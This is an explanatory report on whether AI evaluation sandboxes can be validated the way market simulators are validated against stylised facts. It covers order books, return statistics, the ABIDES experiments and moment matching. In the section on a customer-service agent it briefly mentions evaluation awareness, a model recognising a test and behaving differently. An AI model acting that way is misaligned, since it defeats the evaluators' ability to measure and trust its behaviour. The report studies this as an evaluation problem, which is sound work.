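# Validating AI evaluation sandboxes against deployment statistics: what the stylised-fact tests of market simulation can and cannot offer

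## What are a market simulator, a stylised fact and an AI evaluation sandbox?

A market simulator is a program that imitates a financial exchange. It accepts buy and sell orders, matches them and records the prices. Banks, trading firms and academics use simulators to test trading strategies before they risk money. To judge whether a simulator resembles a real market, they compare its output with statistical regularities that recur, with some exceptions, across many markets, instruments and periods. Economists call such a regularity a stylised fact.

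Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They test an AI system in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated or copied users, tools and data. Once deployed, the system has real users and tools, and its actions have real consequences. A sandbox result is of little use to developers unless it also holds in deployment.

### The limit order book

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each asset it trades, a live record of unfilled buy and sell orders arranged by price. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give this example, with five prices on each side:

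| Shares wanted | Buyers' price (bid) | Sellers' price (ask) | Shares offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |
| 5 | $585.05 | $586.89 | 300 |
| 300 | $585.01 | $586.95 | 50 |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here $585.33. The best ask is the lowest price any seller will take, $585.94. The spread is the gap between the two, 61 cents, and the mid-price is their average, $585.635.

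Traders change the book in three ways. A limit order states the worst price its sender will accept, and if nobody on the other side meets that price, it waits in the book behind earlier orders at the same price. A market order takes the best price available at once. A cancellation withdraws all or part of a waiting order. Cancellations were almost as common as new limit orders in the single hour of data that Balch and colleagues used, with 38,791 full or partial cancellations and about 41,550 new limit orders. Trades are much rarer. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) reports that they make up roughly 2 per cent of all events in the book for Pfizer shares.

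Suppose a buyer sends a market order for 400 shares to the example book. The order takes 200 shares at $585.94 and 200 at $585.98. This leaves the best ask at $586.10 and raises the mid-price by eight cents, to $585.715, without any news about the company. A market order to sell only 36 shares would move the mid-price further, clearing the top two bids and lowering it by 11.5 cents. Market impact is the price change that a trader's own orders cause. Some of it is mechanical, as in these examples. The rest comes afterwards, when other participants see the trade and adjust their own quotes, as *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) describes.

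Researchers usually study price changes as log returns. If p<sub>t</sub> is the price at time t, the log return is

r<sub>t</sub> = ln(p<sub>t</sub>) − ln(p<sub>t−1</sub>).

For the 400-share order this gives ln(585.715) − ln(585.635), about 0.000137, or 0.0137 per cent. For small moves the log return is almost the same as the ordinary percentage change. Log returns are convenient because successive ones add up to the log return over the whole period. A share that gains 10 per cent and then loses 10 per cent ends at 99 per cent of its starting price, even though the percentages sum to zero. Its two log returns sum to ln(0.99), about −0.01005.

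### Why traders simulate, and why a recording is not enough

Balch and colleagues describe a pension fund that decides to cut its holding in one company. A single large market order would fill at successively lower bids and get a poor average price, so the fund's broker splits the sale into small orders spread over time. It is hard to work out on paper which split costs least, and expensive to find out by trial. Other firms simulate markets for different reasons. According to Noble and colleagues, market makers (firms that continuously quote both a bid and an ask) use simulation to stress-test their quoting rules, and brokerages use it to show regulators that they route clients' orders sensibly.

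The simplest market simulator uses market replay, or backtesting, in which a program feeds historical data to a trading strategy in time order and fills its orders at or near the recorded prices. Balch and colleagues described replay in 2019 as by far the most common method, and researchers still publish replay studies.

A market recording contains only one of the many paths each security's price might have followed, and a strategy tuned to that path may fit its chance features, as *Limit Order Book Simulations* (Jain, Firoozye and colleagues, 2024) points out. A more basic problem is that recorded orders cannot react to the order being tested, because the traders who sent them never saw it.

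Balch and colleagues showed this in an experiment. They injected market orders twice the size of the best waiting quote into a recorded morning of trading, using 100 buys and 100 sells, each in its own run. The mid-price jumped and then moved back towards its recorded path, because the historical orders kept arriving unchanged. The researchers then tried large orders in an artificial market of 100 simple programmed traders, running every trial twice from the same random seed, once with the large order and once without. The price in this market settled at a new level, because the large order had removed waiting orders from the book and changed what the other traders held, and their later orders depended on both.

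The second picture better fits existing models of market impact, in which an initial shock fades gradually and sometimes never fades completely. But Balch and colleagues declined to call either method superior, because nobody can observe how a real market would have moved without the order, a limit that applies to every study of this kind.

How much the missing reaction matters depends on the size and frequency of the user's orders. Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *LOB-Bench*, accept the assumption of no market impact for small, well-spaced orders and reject it for large or frequent ones. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), a replay study of one futures contract, suggests a rough threshold. It treats the assumption as mild when the strategy accounts for 4.5 per cent of trading volume and as strained at 6.9 per cent. Those are judgements about one very liquid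 market, and the threshold could differ in others. The direction of the error is less doubtful, and Noble and colleagues write that a simulator that leaves out the effect of the user's own orders overstates profits and understates risk.

An agent-based market simulation generates prices from the orders that many separately programmed traders send to a simulated exchange, instead of using a recording. Wheeler and Varner (2023), in *Scalable Agent-Based Modeling for Complex Financial Market Simulations*, list the parts: the agents, the mechanism through which they interact, the environment (including what each agent can observe), a calibration step that sets the parameters, and a validation step. The agents can be crude. In their platform, one group picks a random portfolio and sends whatever market orders would reach it, while another places limit orders at random distances from the mid-price.

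Such a market does react, and it can enter situations that have not yet occurred in any real market. But it may not resemble any real market, which Balch and colleagues consider the method's main weakness. Validation is meant to address this weakness, usually by testing the simulation against stylised facts.

### Stylised facts, from growth theory to finance

The phrase "stylised fact" comes from the economics of growth. In *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth* (1961), the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor attacked the practice of leaving technical progress and uncertainty out of models and then blaming them when the results do not fit experience. He thought a theorist should begin with a summary of the relevant facts. Because statistics can never be summarised cleanly, he argued, the theorist should be free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual detail" (quoted in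 Skidelsky, *Stylised Facts*, 2017). The tendencies Kaldor listed included steady growth in output per head and a constant ratio of capital to output.

Kaldor's evidence for these facts was thin. Arroyo Abad and Khalifa (2015), in *What are stylized facts?*, note that he mentioned only two countries, the United States and the United Kingdom. The economist Robert Solow later remarked that the facts were certainly stylised, but that one might doubt whether they were facts. All except the constant rate of return on capital have nevertheless held up, at least for developed countries. Arroyo Abad and Khalifa define a stylised fact as a claim about a repeatable pattern that a theory ought to explain, made while openly acknowledging that the data support it only weakly. Better data can later turn it into an ordinary fact.

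Skidelsky defends Kaldor's method but thinks one criticism has some force. Economists who commit to a set of stylised facts find it hard to notice when a trend breaks, and policies inspired by those facts may cause the break.

Finance took over the phrase "stylised fact" for patterns in prices. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had already shown in the 1960s that extreme price changes are far more common than a bell curve allows. *Econophysics* (Chakraborti, Muni Toke and colleagues, 2009) traces the lists of such findings through several reviews of the 1990s to Cont's *Empirical properties of asset returns* (2001), which collects properties common to a wide variety of markets and instruments. Cont admitted that the statements are qualitative and may be too imprecise to separate one model from another, but added, in a passage that Martin Sewell's finance website reproduces, that it takes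 great effort to build any random process with all of the properties at once. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023) observes that none of the properties predicts the price changes themselves.

Kaldor wanted stylised facts as a starting point for theory. Wheeler and Varner instead use them to test a finished simulator's fidelity, by checking whether its output shows the known regularities. Jain and colleagues recommend the same check for simulators that traders use to develop strategies. They also recommend testing the finished strategy on real data that was not used to develop it.

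### A customer-service agent in a sandbox

Suppose a furniture shop wants an AI agent to handle returns and refunds by chat. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that passes messages to the model, keeps the conversation history and runs the tools the model calls. These tools can look up an order, change an address and issue a refund. The shop also supplies a written policy that allows returns within 30 days.

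Before letting the agent talk to customers, the shop's engineers build a sandbox. They copy the order database and connect the tools to the copy. A second language model plays the customer, working from a brief that the agent cannot see. In one brief, the customer bought a lamp 40 days ago, wants the money back and, if refused, will say that it arrived broken. The two models exchange messages until the conversation ends. An automatic grader then compares the copied database with the state it should be in, which for this brief means no refund. The engineers restore the database after each task and calculate a score after 500 tasks.

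That score reflects the whole arrangement, and *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how many parts besides the language model contribute to it. One harness may repair and retry a badly formed tool request that another would reject. The harness also decides what to drop when a conversation outgrows the model's memory. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness, the difference supports a conclusion about the models under that harness, but if each has a harness tuned for it, the scores compare two complete products. Zhu and colleagues liken using the same harness to testing in a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wings fairly but can't be sure the result will hold in conditions they did not test.

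For the furniture shop, the untested conditions might include these:

| | In the sandbox | In deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 500 cases about returns, written in advance | Whatever customers bring, including requests nobody foresaw |
| Users | A language model with a short brief, fluent and patient | People who mistype, give up halfway or try to cheat |
| Tools | Copies that respond at once | Live systems that time out or change without notice |
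| State | A fresh database for every task | One database that carries earlier mistakes forward |
| Duration | A dozen messages | Disputes that run for days over several chats |
| Stakes | None, since a reset undoes every refund | Real money and real furniture |

The model may also recognise the test as a test and behave differently for that reason, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The engineers could replay old chats instead of inventing customers, but they would then have the same problem as the traders. A recorded customer responds to what the previous agent wrote, so if the new agent asks for a photograph of the broken lamp, the recording contains no reply. A simulated customer can reply, but the reply may be one that no real customer would give. Something like market impact can also arise, because once word spreads that the agent believes every story about broken lamps, more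 customers will tell one.

### Three senses of transfer

Transfer is the degree to which a result measured in a sandbox also holds in deployment. The word covers three claims, and the shop may need only one of them.

Suppose the shop tests agents from three suppliers, and they grant wrongful refunds in 2, 5 and 9 per cent of sandbox tasks. In deployment the figures are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 per cent of chats. The ranking of the systems has transferred, which is all the shop needs to choose a supplier, but the rates have not. The gap would be unsurprising if the engineers had filled the sandbox with difficult cases, but it matters for the budget. Over 50,000 chats, the sandbox rate for the best agent implies 1,000 wrongful refunds, while the true number is 200.

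The remaining claim is about the direction of change: a change that improves the sandbox result also improves the deployment result. Suppose the engineers rewrite the best agent's instructions and its sandbox rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent. The direction transfers if the rewrite also lowers the deployment rate, by any amount. If the deployment rate instead rises from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, the agent still beats both competitors, so the ranking of suppliers still holds, but the shop has made its service worse by relying on a sandbox result. The direction can also transfer when the ranking does not, since a rewrite might help every agent in both settings while the sandbox puts the wrong agent first.

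Equal rates are the most demanding of the three. If every rate carried over exactly, the ranking and the direction would too. If rates carry over only approximately, the ranking and direction are preserved only for differences larger than the error. There is also sampling error. A rate of 2 per cent on 500 tasks is based on ten failures, and a standard 95 per cent interval around it runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. More tasks of the same kind would narrow that interval but would not make the sandbox represent the shop's real customers any better.

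This report examines a proposal to apply the market modellers' check to AI evaluation sandboxes. Researchers would measure a fixed list of statistics on records of real AI use and compare each sandbox's records with the resulting reference catalogue. A close enough match would count as evidence that the sandbox's results transfer to deployment.

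## Which regularities must a simulated market reproduce?

*Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019), a paper by researchers at J.P. Morgan, Georgia Tech and Imperial College London, has one of the longer lists. It collects some 22 stylised facts from earlier research in five groups: returns, volumes and order flow, patterns over the day and year, market impact, and correlation across assets. The researchers then ran a simulated exchange and checked whether it reproduced seven of these facts.

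The entries on returns go back to Cont's 2001 paper, which lists eleven facts and treats them as constraints on any model of prices. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (Safari, Janisch and Lehéricy, 2025) reports that the Black–Scholes model, the basis of much option pricing, satisfies only two of them.

### Returns

The autocorrelation of a series at lag τ is the correlation between its values and the values τ steps later. For returns, corr(r<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t+τ</sub>) is close to zero once τ exceeds about 20 minutes. *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) attributes this to arbitrageurs. If a rise made another rise likely, they would trade on the pattern until it disappeared. At very short lags, returns calculated from trade prices have negative autocorrelation because successive trades often alternate between the bid and the ask.

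Returns also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution (the bell curve). Far from the centre, the probability of a move larger than x falls roughly as a power law:

P(|r| > x) ∝ x<sup>−α</sup>, with α between 2 and 5 for most data sets.

If α is 3, a move of at least six standard deviations is one eighth as likely as a move of at least three. Under a normal distribution it is less than a millionth as likely. Modellers often summarise the tails with the excess kurtosis,

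K = mean of (r − r̄)<sup>4</sup> / σ<sup>4</sup> − 3,

where r̄ is the mean return and σ the standard deviation. K is zero for a normal distribution and positive for heavier tails. It shrinks as the interval over which one measures returns grows from minutes to days and weeks, which Cont called aggregational Gaussianity.

The direction of the next price change is hard to predict, but its size is not. Large changes tend to follow large changes, of either sign, and this is volatility clustering (volatility is the size of price fluctuations, usually the standard deviation of returns). Vyetrenko and colleagues measure it with corr(r<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>, r<sub>t+τ</sub><sup>2</sup>), which stays positive over several days. The autocorrelation of absolute returns fades slowly:

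corr(|r<sub>t</sub>|, |r<sub>t+τ</sub>|) ∝ τ<sup>−β</sup>, with β between 0.2 and 0.4.

With β at 0.3, the correlation halves each time the lag grows tenfold, so a quarter of the lag-1 value remains at lag 100. An exponential decay that also halved between lags 1 and 10 would leave about 1/2,000 of that value by lag 100. The distinction matters because the popular GARCH models, in which today's volatility depends on yesterday's, produce exponential decay.

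The other entries on returns come without numerical ranges:

- Intermittency: volatility comes in irregular bursts.
- Volume–volatility correlation: prices move more when more shares change hands.
- The leverage effect: volatility tends to rise after prices fall.
- Gain/loss asymmetry: stocks suffer large falls without equally large rises.
- Asymmetry in timescales: volatility measured over long intervals predicts short-interval volatility better than the reverse.

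Cont's list includes one fact that *Get Real* leaves out, conditional heavy tails. Even after a modeller rescales returns to remove volatility clustering, their tails remain heavier than those of a normal distribution, though lighter than before.

### One calculation by hand

Suppose a simulator produces these eight one-minute returns, in hundredths of a per cent:

1, −1, 3, 3, −3, −3, 1, −1

The returns have a mean of zero, and their squares add up to 40. Multiplying each return by the next one and adding the products gives −1 − 3 + 9 − 9 + 9 − 3 − 1 = 1. Dividing this by 40 gives 0.025, so there is almost no linear autocorrelation at a lag of one minute.

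The test for volatility clustering repeats the calculation on the squares, which are 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1. Their mean is 5, so their deviations are −4, −4, 4, 4, 4, 4, −4, −4. The squared deviations sum to 128. The products of neighbouring deviations sum to 16 − 16 + 16 + 16 + 16 − 16 + 16 = 48, which gives 48/128 = 0.375. The series therefore matches a market on two entries. It fails on heavy tails because the mean fourth power is 41 and the variance is 5, so K = 41/25 − 3 = −1.36, and its tails are lighter than those of a normal distribution.

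Eight returns are far too few for a real test. If n returns are independent and have moderate tails, their sample autocorrelation falls within about ±1.96/√n in 95 per cent of samples. For eight returns that range is ±0.69, so even the 0.375 could be due to chance. Narrowing the range to ±0.05 requires about 1,540 returns, or four trading days of one-minute data or six years of daily data.

### Orders, volumes and the trading day

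A simulator can produce plausible prices from implausible orders, so the second group of facts describes the order stream itself. Most of the entries name a family of distributions, and some give a range for its exponent:

| Quantity | Reported shape | Reported range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size x of limit orders | density ∝ x<sup>−(1+μ)</sup> | 1+μ about 2 |
| Size x of market orders | density ∝ x<sup>−(1+μ)</sup> | 1+μ from 2.3 to 2.7 |
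| Distance Δ of a new limit order from the best price | density ∝ Δ<sup>−(1+μ)</sup> | 1+μ about 1.6 |
| Lifetime T of a limit order until filled or cancelled | density ∝ T<sup>−(1+μ)</sup> | 1+μ from 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Shares V waiting at the best bid or ask | gamma, density ∝ V<sup>γ−1</sup>e<sup>−V</sup> | γ at most 1 |
| Number of orders in a fixed window | gamma or lognormal | none |
| Time between orders | exponential, lognormal or Weibull | none |

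An exponent of 2 for limit orders means that orders of at least 1,000 shares are about a tenth as common as orders of at least 100. For market orders the exponent is 2.5, and the larger orders are about a thirtieth as common. The fit varies by product. Real traders also prefer round numbers, so an order for 100 shares is much more common than one for 99 or 101.

Order lifetimes follow a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, so their distribution has no finite mean. The average lifetime in a sample therefore depends heavily on the few orders that lasted longest, and a modeller who compared only averages could reject a good simulator or accept a bad one. The last regularity in the group, which has no formula, is that order flow is correlated over time because traders' orders depend on one another's.

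Trading activity also varies with the time of day and the date. In most stock markets, volume follows a U-shaped curve: it is highest just after the open, falls in the middle of the day and rises again before the close. Currency markets have a U-shaped curve for each of the New York, London and Tokyo sessions. Volume jumps around economic announcements and drops on holidays, and in some markets, such as electricity futures, it varies with the seasons. Spreads are usually narrower when volume is high.

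For market impact, Vyetrenko and colleagues cut the record into short intervals and calculate how one-sided the orders were in each:

P = |V<sub>buy</sub> − V<sub>sell</sub>| / (V<sub>buy</sub> + V<sub>sell</sub>).

If buy orders total 700 shares and sell orders 300, the imbalance P is 400/1,000, or 0.4. Researchers then group intervals with similar P, average the mid-price move M within each group and fit a curve M ≈ αP<sup>β</sup>. (These α and β are unrelated to the exponents for returns.) The catalogue gives no range for α or β, only the expectation that larger imbalances go with larger moves.

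The final group applies to simulators with several assets. A stock index must move closely with its main constituents, and futures with different delivery dates on the same commodity must move together. Extreme returns can be strongly correlated across stocks even when ordinary returns are not, so a simulator with the right average correlation may still understate how much a portfolio loses in a crisis.

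### The ABIDES experiment

Vyetrenko and colleagues tested part of the catalogue on ABIDES (Agent-Based Interactive Discrete Event Simulation), an open-source program that imitates an exchange like NASDAQ. Traders in ABIDES can see the order book, place an order or cancel one only by sending messages to the exchange. The program keeps time in nanoseconds and delays each message to allow for computing and transmission time.

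The researchers compared two populations of 100 traders. One consisted entirely of zero-intelligence traders, which ignore the order book. Each arrives at random times with a noisy estimate of the stock's true value and trades on that. The mixed population kept 50 of these and added three other kinds:

- One market maker cancels its old orders every ten seconds and places new ones on both sides of the book.
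- Twenty-four momentum traders compare the last 20 mid-prices with the last 50 and buy if the recent ones are higher, otherwise sell.
- Twenty-five "heuristic belief learning" traders use recent orders to estimate how likely each limit price is to trade, and choose the price with the best expected gain.

For real returns, the researchers used the one-minute returns of 50 US stocks, drawn at random for each trading day of 2011. For real orders, they used the NASDAQ order book of JPMorgan's own shares (ticker JPM) for June 2019.

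| Statistic | Real data | 100 zero-intelligence traders | Mixed population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-minute and ten-minute returns | Heavy tails that thin with the interval | Reproduced | Reproduced, closer to the data |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation of returns, in 30-minute windows | Sharp peak at zero | Failed | Failed, though the overall shape is closer |
| Autocorrelation of squared returns | Decays with lag | Decays | Decays |
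| Volume–volatility correlation | Skewed and widely spread | Failed | Failed |
| Orders per five minutes | Gamma distribution fits | Gamma fits | Gamma fits |
| Time between orders | Weibull distribution fits | No separate verdict | Failed: too many gaps near zero |
| Volume over the day | U-shaped | No separate verdict | Reversed: least trading at open and close |

The mixed population produced returns closer to those of real markets, but it failed four of the seven checks, and two of its successes are weak evidence. The autocorrelation of squared returns decayed, but the fact to be reproduced is how slowly it decays. The gamma distribution is flexible enough to fit many sets of counts. The researchers judged the matches from plotted curves and fitted distributions, and did not calculate how far apart the real and simulated data were.

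The reversed daily volume is the easiest failure to understand. None of the simulated traders' rules depends on the time of day, whereas many real traders want to close their positions before the exchange shuts. Vyetrenko and colleagues suggest requiring the agents to do the same. They think correlated order flow is harder to reproduce and will probably need traders that learn from one another's behaviour.

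The comparison takes its return statistics from stocks of every kind in 2011 and its order statistics from one large bank's shares in 2019. No single real market produced both sets, so a simulator could match both without matching any market that has existed.

### Five configurations and a market replay

The 2020 conference version of *Get Real*, by Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, has a larger experiment. Two simple kinds of trader now make up most of the market. The 5,000 noise traders each send one market order a day, with random size and direction. The 100 value traders each arrive many times and compare the price with a noisy reading of the stock's "fundamental", the value the simulation assigns to it.

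Configurations 1 and 3 contain only these traders, while configurations 2 and 4 add a market maker and 25 momentum traders. The fundamental is a random process in configurations 1 and 2 and a real historical price series in 3 and 4. Configuration 5 is market replay. The researchers again used returns from 2011, now with 30 stocks a day, and replaced the JPM order data with IBM's for June 2019.

No configuration was best on every measure. Configuration 3 had the most realistic tails and lack of autocorrelation. Adding the market maker and momentum traders improved the order flow but made the tails too thin, apparently because the market maker steadied prices. Configuration 2 had the most realistic volatility clustering. All four agent-based configurations failed to reproduce the volume–volatility correlation and had too many orders arriving almost simultaneously.

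The U-shaped daily volume now appeared because the researchers drew the noise traders' arrival times from a U-shaped distribution. Real prices similarly shaped the returns in Configuration 3, because its value traders followed them. Such inputs may make a simulator more useful, but the matches they produce are poor evidence that its traders interact as real ones do. Readers of a list of matched facts therefore need to know which ones the modeller supplied.

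Market replay is an extreme case. Its output is the historical record, so Vyetrenko and colleagues expected it to be the most realistic configuration on the stylised facts "by definition", but it cannot react to a new order. They added a trader that sent a market order every minute from 11:00 to 11:30, for 1, 10 or 50 per cent of the volume traded since its previous order. After 11:30, the mid-price fell back in the replay but stayed displaced in configuration 4, which matched the result of Balch and colleagues. Larger orders displaced it further, as they do in real markets. But the researchers had first reduced the value traders' arrival rate by a factor of about 1.4 to get a more realistic impact curve. The experiment therefore shows that the simulator can produce lasting impact, but gives little evidence of whether it would have predicted the right amount.

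Later papers disagree about whether the remaining failures call for more sophisticated traders. Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets*, simulated the US stock market with several exchanges, realistic message delays and detailed auction rules, and put a single learning trader among simple ones. The combination reproduced the stylised facts more accurately than their baseline of simple traders. By contrast, *An Agent-Based Model With Realistic Financial Time Series* (2022) reports matching most facts about returns, volume, trade sizes, the time between trades and spreads with a fairly simple model. It also applies the facts more strictly than *Get Real*, holding that a model should be rejected if it does not consistently reproduce them, which would rule out every ABIDES configuration.

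### Do real markets still pass?

A strict test is fair only if real markets pass it. Cont assembled the eleven facts from studies of different assets, and for two decades nobody checked all of them on one set of stocks. Markets had also changed, with the typical median gap between trades for the 30 large US companies in the Dow Jones index falling from about 23 seconds in the mid-1990s to about 0.7 milliseconds in 2018.

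*Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* tests the full list on every trade in the 30 Dow stocks over 103 days, from October 2018 to March 2019. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2025, *Quantitative Finance*) looked for patterns that held across all 30 stocks and did not appear in artificial series of random noise. Safari and colleagues covered more markets and a longer period, with monthly prices back to 1871, daily and one-minute data from several regions, and data on Bitcoin and Ethereum.

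| Cont's fact | Dow 30 stocks, within the day | Many markets, up to 150 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No autocorrelation of returns | Yes | Yes, except cryptocurrencies |
| Heavy tails | Yes | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | No | Yes |
| Tails thin at longer horizons | Yes | Apparently |
| Intermittency | Yes | Probably; no standard test exists |
| Volatility clustering | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional heavy tails | Yes | Yes |
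| Slow decay for absolute returns | Yes | Yes |
| Leverage effect | No | In many assets, not always at once |
| Volume–volatility correlation | Yes, in clock time | Yes, where volume data existed |
| Asymmetry in timescales | No | Yes |

Heavy tails, volatility clustering and slow decay appear in every dataset. The fitted decay exponents β are 0.38 for monthly data, 0.45 for daily data, 0.33 for one-minute data and 0.28 for cryptocurrencies. The daily exponent lies outside Cont's range, but its standard error is 0.07. The Dow stocks also show intermittency. If their extreme one-minute returns arrived independently, the variance of the number per half-hour would roughly equal the mean, but it was 2.6 to 4.7 times the mean.

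The two studies disagree most clearly about gain/loss asymmetry and asymmetry in timescales, partly because they measured different things. Cont's wording allows several tests of gain/loss asymmetry. The Dow study compared the skewness of returns and counted extreme gains and losses, while Safari and colleagues compared how fast the two tails thin out. The studies also used different assets. Safari and colleagues used indices, commodities, bonds and currencies, not single shares, and earlier research had found a gain/loss asymmetry in stock indices but not in individual stocks. One proposed reason is that stocks tend to fall together.

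The Dow study mentions an agent-based "speculation game" that reproduces ten of the eleven facts and misses only gain/loss asymmetry. If modellers used the list as a scorecard, the missing asymmetry would count as a defect, even though the study's 30 real stocks also lack it.

A stylised fact can also depend on how time is measured. When the Dow researchers counted time in trades instead of minutes, the correlation between volume and volatility disappeared, and the tails of the return distribution thinned more regularly as the horizon grew. Many simulators advance one event at a time, so comparing their output with minute-by-minute data may show a difference that comes only from how time is measured.

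### Which facts need long samples

A busy stock produces tens of thousands of trades a day, so a few weeks of records are enough to estimate the distribution of order sizes or the U-shaped pattern of trading volume over the day. Regularities that involve rare events or long memory need much more data, and for some of them more data helps less than one would expect.

Kurtosis is the clearest case, because its theoretical value is infinite if the tail exponent α is 4 or less, which Cont's range of 2 to 5 allows. The kurtosis of a sample is still finite, but a handful of extreme returns determine it, and it tends to grow with the sample size. This may help explain why the excess kurtosis of one-minute returns ranges from about 10 to more than 1,000 across the Dow stocks. Comparing the kurtosis of one simulated day with that of six real months would therefore be misleading even if the simulator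 were perfect.

Cont warns in a 2005 chapter that sample autocorrelations can also have very large errors when a series has both heavy tails and long memory, and that in some processes they converge to random values as the sample grows. The errors are larger for squared returns, which *Get Real* uses to measure volatility clustering, than for returns. Absolute returns also show the clustering more strongly than squared returns do. Autocorrelations can decay slowly even without long memory if the market moves from a calm period to a turbulent one partway through the sample.

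The thinning of tails is inherently hard to test because longer intervals leave fewer returns. Safari and colleagues applied two tests to returns over 256 months. One no longer rejected a normal distribution, while the other, which is more sensitive to the tails, still did at the 5 per cent level. But 150 years contain only seven such intervals for each market. As they point out, a small sample is likely to miss the extremes and look normal even if the underlying distribution is not.

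The leverage effect and the two asymmetries are weak and easy to miss in a single stock. Earlier studies found the leverage effect and asymmetry in timescales by pooling daily returns from 280 stocks over ten years. Another study, using five-minute returns from 133 stocks, found the asymmetry in timescales but no significant leverage effect. The Dow study therefore recommends reserving these three facts for simulators that include several assets and sample prices infrequently. That leaves eight of Cont's facts for a simulator of one stock's intraday trading, or seven if it measures time in trades.

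Cont's 2005 chapter offers a way around some of the problems with estimation. A modeller can calculate the same sample autocorrelations on simulated and real returns and check whether they behave alike, without knowing the true autocorrelation of the market's returns. The two samples should have the same length and sampling interval, so that the estimates are subject to the same kinds of error.

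## How is the distance between simulated and real data measured?

Suppose the lag-1 autocorrelation of squared returns is 0.20 in a real sample and 0.15 in a simulated one of the same length. A researcher who compares plotted curves by eye, as Vyetrenko and colleagues did, could call that a match or a failure. To turn the gap into a score, the researcher needs an estimate of how much the statistic varies between real samples, and a rule for combining this gap with the gaps in tails, volumes and spreads.

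### Moment matching

Franke and Westerhoff (2011), in *Structural Stochastic Volatility in Asset Pricing Dynamics*, fitted seven small models of the stock market to 6,866 daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2007. In each model, traders switch between following trends and betting that the price will return to its fundamental value. The researchers reduced the returns to nine summary statistics, or moments: the lag-1 autocorrelation of returns, the thickness of the tails, the mean absolute return, and the autocorrelation of absolute returns at lags of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 days.

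The tails were measured with the Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate the tail exponent α. It takes the largest 5 per cent of absolute returns, divides each by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. For the S&P 500 the average is 0.301, so α is about 3.3, well within Cont's range.

The distance between a simulation and the market is then

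J = (m − m<sub>real</sub>)′ W (m − m<sub>real</sub>),

where m is the column of nine simulated moments, m<sub>real</sub> the column of real ones and W a matrix of weights, the inverse of the moments' covariance matrix. If the moments were uncorrelated, J would be the sum of the squared gaps, each divided by the sampling variance of its moment. The gap of 0.05 in the opening example would add 1 to J if the autocorrelation had a standard error of 0.05, and 25 if the standard error were 0.01.

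Those variances must be estimated from a single real history, so Franke and Westerhoff used a block bootstrap. They cut the history into 27 blocks of 250 consecutive days, drew 27 blocks at random with repeats allowed, and joined them into a new series. Keeping neighbouring days together preserves most of the volatility clustering. They repeated this 5,000 times, using blocks of 750 days instead for the autocorrelations at long lags.

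The resampled series also provide a test. Franke and Westerhoff calculated J for each of them and set a threshold that 95 per cent of the values fall below. A model's moment-specific p-value is the share of its simulated runs that fall below the same threshold. A simulator whose distances were spread like those of the resampled data would score 95 per cent. The term "p-value" can mislead, because researchers usually reject a model only if its p-value is under 5 per cent, so a model passes this test even if nine tenths of its runs look unlike the market.

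Their other measure, the moment coverage ratio, is how often a simulated moment falls inside the 95 per cent confidence interval around its real value. The joint ratio counts only the runs in which all nine moments fall inside their intervals. If the moments were independent, even the process that generated the real data would achieve this in only 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 63 per cent, of runs, and the resampled S&P data did so in 32.6 per cent. This last figure serves as a noise floor because it reflects the distance between samples of real data, and a simulator cannot be faulted for a smaller distance than that.

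The two measures disagreed about which model was best. In the "discrete choice" model below, the attractiveness of each strategy directly sets the share of traders who use it. In the "transition probability" model, attractiveness changes traders' chances of switching strategies. Traders in both models tend to follow the majority.

| Per cent of runs | Discrete choice | Transition probability | Resampled real data |
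| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moment-specific p-value | 32.6 | 24.0 | 95 by construction |
| Joint coverage of nine moments | 10.1 | 22.1 | 32.6 |
| Coverage of tail thickness | 23.4 | 53.3 | 81.2 |
| Coverage of mean absolute return | 54.4 | 64.9 | 66.8 |
| Coverage of lag-100 autocorrelation | 69.1 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The discrete choice model had the better p-value but usually got the tails wrong, which lowered its joint ratio. When Franke and Westerhoff re-estimated the model to raise its joint ratio, the ratio rose to 26.6 per cent, the best of any model, but the p-value fell to 19.5 per cent. They found similar trade-offs within single models. One set of parameters raised the transition probability model's tail coverage from 53.3 to 76.1 per cent but lowered its coverage of the lag-25 autocorrelation from 65.2 to 48.5 per cent. The choice of measure and its weights therefore partly determines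 which simulator counts as realistic.

### The same test on a flash-crash simulator

Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, applied both measures to an agent-based simulation that advances in steps of 100 milliseconds. It imitates trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures, the contracts in which the flash crash of 6 May 2010 began. The price fell almost 6 per cent within minutes that afternoon and then recovered most of the loss. Their distance has four parts:

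D = w<sub>1</sub>Δ<sub>Hill</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>V</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>Δ<sub>ACF1</sub> + w<sub>4</sub>Δ<sub>ACF2</sub>.

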